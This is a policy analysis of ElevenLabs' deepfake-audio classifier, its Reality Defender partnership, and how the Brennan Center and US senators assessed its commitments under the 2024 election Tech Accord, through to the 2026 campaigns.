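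The benefit of the data alone is easy to overstate. The Berkeley group and Li and colleagues both made their own ElevenLabs clips for testing, and a detection company could do the same with an ordinary account. But an ordinary account wouldn't give the company access to a model that ElevenLabs has not yet released.

The day after the announcement, ValidSoft, a competitor, warned in *Combating Deepfake Audio* (2024) that Reality Defender's detector might end up recognising only fakes made with ElevenLabs' tools. That now looks unlikely, since about 80% of the training data came from other sources. ValidSoft also criticised watermarking, which Reality Defender's method doesn't depend on. By August 2025, ValidSoft and Reality Defender had formed an alliance.

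The lack of public evidence that the partnership has improved detection is a more serious problem. Both companies benefit from calling it a success, and neither has to support that claim. They could also let the partnership lapse without telling anyone. Other detection companies don't automatically get the same early access, so a bank that uses one of them may be less well protected against ElevenLabs' next model.

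Better detection also comes too late to stop someone from cloning a voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports named ElevenLabs among four companies with "no meaningful barriers" to cloning a person's voice without consent, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Users only had to tick a box saying they had permission. ElevenLabs pointed to other safeguards, including a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, but that block would not stop someone from cloning a private person's voice to call their relatives.

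ElevenLabs could make the partnership easier to judge without opening its models to everyone. With each new release, it could publish a few hundred labelled clips in several languages, including copies that have gone through a phone line. Reality Defender could then report its error rates on them, and other companies and universities could run the same test.

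## What ElevenLabs reported under the election accord, and how it was graded

ElevenLabs reported both the classifier and the Reality Defender deal as work under the Tech Accord, which technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The fake Biden robocall had gone out less than four weeks earlier. ElevenLabs signed the accord alongside 26 other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

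### What the signatories promised

The accord covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images, such as the robocall, that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials or mislead voters about when, where and how to vote.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) contains eight voluntary commitments, which the companies made only "through 2024". The companies set no targets, agreed on no common way to measure progress, and gave no outsider the right to audit them.

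Most of the commitments are to make an effort, such as supporting the development of technology, working towards labelling AI content and seeking to detect it. The first commitment lists classifiers and watermarks only as examples of what companies could develop. The companies also acknowledged that no combination of such tools "can fully mitigate risks" from deceptive election content. That was an honest description of the technology, but it also meant a signatory could keep its promise with a detector that often failed.

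### Which commitments the tools served

ElevenLabs did not match its work to the numbered commitments in its public updates. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, did so when it graded the signatories in February 2025. The Brennan Center credited ElevenLabs with the following:

| Commitment | Work credited to ElevenLabs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to identify AI content or its origin | AI Speech Classifier, metadata, membership of industry groups | Met |
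| 2. Assess models for election risks | Automated scans, human moderators, outside threat-intelligence advice | Met |
| 3. Detect deceptive content on distribution platforms | AI Speech Classifier, blocked voices, monitoring, Reality Defender, Loccus | Met |
| 4. Respond to deceptive content | Usage policy, blocking, tracing clips to accounts | Met |
| 5. Share tools and practices across the industry | Reality Defender, Loccus, industry groups | Met |
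| 6. Tell the public how the company handles deceptive content | Published usage policy | Partly met |
| 7. Work with outside experts and civil society | Joint work on content policies, support for legislation, Berkeley research | Met |
| 8. Raise public awareness | None | Not met |

The classifier fits the first commitment easily but the third less well, because the third concerns deceptive content on a signatory's own "online distribution platforms", and people mostly post audio made with ElevenLabs elsewhere. The classifier checks only what someone uploads, so it can't find a fake circulating on a social network or by phone. The Brennan Center gave ElevenLabs full marks on the third commitment, though it could have marked it as not applicable, as it did for the chip designer Arm.

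The Reality Defender deal matters most for the fifth commitment, in which companies promised to share good practice and explore ways of sharing tools. Giving a detection company access to models and data goes further than joining an industry group. Amazon, which mainly listed memberships, got only "partially met" on this commitment, so the deal is probably why ElevenLabs got a better grade.

### An old tool and a new promise

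ElevenLabs released the classifier in June 2023, eight months before the accord, and announced the Reality Defender deal in July 2024, five months after it. Only the deal could have resulted from the accord, and it may not have. Bloomberg Law described the deal as following researchers' concerns about the robocall, which would have given ElevenLabs enough reason to act without the accord.

There is a good argument for counting the classifier anyway. The signatories wrote that they would "continue to build upon efforts" they had already made, and excluding existing tools would penalize companies for acting early. Voters also benefit equally from a tool whether it launched before or after the Munich conference.

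But the classifier existed before the pledge, so its existence isn't evidence that the pledge changed anything. To show a change, ElevenLabs would have needed to improve the classifier during 2024, or at least report how well it was working. The robocall was an obvious place to start, but the classifier still missed it a month after the signing. ElevenLabs described no improvement to the tool in either of its public election updates that year. In October it mentioned "improved proprietary classifiers," but those look for prohibited content on its own platform.

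### Four accounts of the same work

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent every signatory nine questions on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer. According to his office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), he asked whether each company had worked on "widely-available detection tools" and what it had done to help independent media verify recordings. Warner wrote that the accord's impact would depend on how effective the companies' measures were, but did not ask how often their detection tools were right.

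ElevenLabs' reply appears to date from 8 August, nearly 11 weeks after the deadline. MeriTalk (2024) listed 19 companies whose answers Warner published on 7 August, "after months of prodding", and ElevenLabs was not among them. Warner's office later added ElevenLabs' reply to the page. According to the Brennan Center's summary, ElevenLabs cited the classifier, its partnerships with Reality Defender and Loccus, and its general support for watermarks and metadata. The summary doesn't include an error rate or mention the robocall, though a summary could easily omit either.

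Warner criticised the signatories as a group for a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies*, 2024). He saw little sign of sustained work with local media, civic institutions and election officials. He said that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that the industry had no robust, standard system for sharing information about harmful content.

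If ElevenLabs' reply arrived a day after that statement, Warner can't have been referring to it. Some of the criticism also doesn't fit ElevenLabs well, since the company had a web form for reporting misuse and could trace a clip to an account and ban the user. The point about helping the media fits better, since ElevenLabs had not answered PolitiFact's questions that March.

ElevenLabs next reported in September, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) on the accord's website. The update covers signatories' progress since February. ElevenLabs listed the classifier near the top of its entry without giving the tool's release date, so a reader could easily think it was a product of the accord.

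ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), published a week before the US election, did give the June 2023 date. The company also reported that it had tightened its rules against political campaigning and the impersonation of candidates, and expanded its block on public figures' voices. It was also embedding signed metadata in its audio, following an industry standard, so that social media platforms could recognise the audio as AI-generated.

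For a fake like the robocall, the block on voices may matter more than any detector. If the block had recognised Biden's voice, Paul Carpenter could not have made the audio he handed over. The metadata would not have helped voters, because a phone line carries only sound.

The fourth account was an emailed reply to the Brennan Center. On 18 December 2024, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center asked ElevenLabs for a written statement on its progress, preferably organised by commitment. Alex Haskell of ElevenLabs replied within three hours with a few lines that pointed to the October post. The Brennan Center (2025) later published the exchange.

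ElevenLabs did not give an error rate or mention the classifier's result on the robocall in the September entry, the October post or the email. It could have repeated its accuracy figures from 2023, but the figure for compressed audio would have been awkward to give without explaining the robocall. One of the accord's seven goals was for companies to evaluate and learn from their experience with deceptive content. Explaining why the classifier missed the robocall, and what the company had done about it, would have served that goal better than describing the tool again.

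### How the Brennan Center graded it

The Brennan Center published the grades on 13 February 2025 in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*. It rated each company on each commitment in three reporting rounds: the replies to Warner, the entries on the accord's website and the answers to the Center's own request. It kept the best of the three grades.

According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a company had to claim specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples to earn a "met". The reviewers assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside information. A "met" therefore means that ElevenLabs described suitable work in enough detail, but does not show whether the work succeeded.

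ElevenLabs met six commitments, partly met one and failed one. It got the same grades in all three rounds, so counting only its best grades did not change the result. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were the only companies to answer every time. Fewer than half of the signatories submitted an entry to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center.

The result compares well with those of larger companies. Google met all eight commitments, but Amazon met five, and Adobe and Anthropic met four each. Some of that gap reflects how willing companies were to file reports, since a company that never submitted one generally failed by default. About two-thirds of the Brennan Center's "not met" ratings were for missing submissions.

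ElevenLabs lost marks on transparency because it had published its rules but no record of the deceptive election content it removed and no updates on its research into tracing the origin of audio. The criticism was fair, because the public would have learned more from how many fake candidate clips ElevenLabs caught, and how it caught them, than from the rules.

The failing grade on public awareness looks harsh, because the accord's examples for that commitment include tools that give people useful context about what they see online, and a free public classifier is arguably one of those. ElevenLabs had also mentioned "raising awareness around deepfakes" with governments, universities and civil society groups on the accord's website, without giving details. The Brennan Center recorded similar work in ElevenLabs' reply to Warner, but credited it to the fifth commitment.

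The grade for assessing models, however, looks generous. The signatories promised to study the risks their models posed, but the Brennan Center accepted ElevenLabs' monitoring of what users generate as evidence of this. Amazon gave a similar answer about scanning in its reply to Warner but was graded only "partially met", because it had not shown that it had evaluated each service for this risk.

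Checking the claims might not have lowered ElevenLabs' grade for the classifier. An auditor who knew about the robocall would still have found a working public tool, which is roughly what the first commitment called for. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits and report in more detail. Without an agreed test, such as a minimum detection rate on phone recordings, those audits would mostly confirm that the tools exist.

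### Two senators' letters in 2026

Warner renewed his requests before the 2026 midterms in a letter to ElevenLabs and 16 other companies on 16 March. The Office of Senator Mark Warner published the full letter in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Warner asked makers of generative AI to share their detection methods or internal classifiers, through trusted channels, with social media platforms, other AI companies and trustworthy news organisations. He also asked for "rapid-response" channels through which verified newsrooms and civil society groups could use the companies' detection tools.

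ElevenLabs could offer the free classifier and Reality Defender's access to its models as partial answers, but neither gives a newsroom a person to call. A reporter who gets a 2% score on a voicemail needs someone at ElevenLabs to examine the recording and search the company's records for a matching clip. That search might fail if the recording is a poor copy, but only ElevenLabs can attempt it.

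ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have published a reply to Warner. In June, Bernard (2026) surveyed AI companies' election plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. A single line mentions ElevenLabs, along with Mistral and Snap, as having election policies and some guardrails.

In April Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs and three other voice-cloning companies about phone scams. She cited the robocall, which had gone out in her state. She asked whether ElevenLabs had a tool to detect its own audio and whether the public could use it (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The classifier had been public for nearly three years by then. She also asked whether ElevenLabs watermarked its audio and whether the public and the police could detect the watermark.

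Hassan asked for figures on prevention, including how many attempts to clone blocked voices ElevenLabs had caught, how many had succeeded, and what percentage it stopped in real time. Her only questions about the detection tool were whether it existed and who could use it, much like Warner's in 2024.

In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), an ElevenLabs spokesperson pointed to "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including the block on public figures' voices and reviews by software and staff. The quoted statement does not mention the classifier, and ElevenLabs does not seem to have published a formal reply to Hassan. The company began watermarking two months later, which gave it a better answer to her question about watermarks.

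### The Brazilian and US campaigns

In July 2026 ElevenLabs published a post promising to train Comprova's fact-checkers in Brazil. Comprova is a sensible partner because its members check suspicious recordings for a living and can combine the classifier's score with other reporting, which most voters can't do.

The AI Speech Classifier is a harder choice to defend because it is unreliable on audio from the company's newer speech models, so a fact-checker could wrongly clear a recent fake. If the training also covers the Audio Detector, that would help mainly with watermarked audio. ElevenLabs also doesn't seem to have published error rates for Portuguese or for voice messages forwarded through a messaging app.

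ElevenLabs also agreed to supply the technology for a voice version of the Electoral Assistant, which Brazil's Superior Electoral Court uses to answer voters' questions on its website, its app and WhatsApp. The classifier would be correct to identify a genuine recording of that assistant as ElevenLabs audio, but the recording would not be a fake. Comprova's members would therefore need to find out who issued a recording as well as which software made it.

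It is unclear whether the training took place before Brazil voted in October. There seems to be no public account of a fact-checker using either of ElevenLabs' tools to settle a dispute over a recording in the Brazilian campaign or the US midterms.

Americans still had reason to want such a tool. In October the FBI warned of scams aimed at midterm voters and donors, and Markovic (2026) reported in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that scammers were cloning candidates' voices. Chatbots were unlikely to help people check a suspicious call. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the popular chatbots in the Brennan Center's latest tests could not identify AI-generated audio, images or video, even when they had made it themselves.
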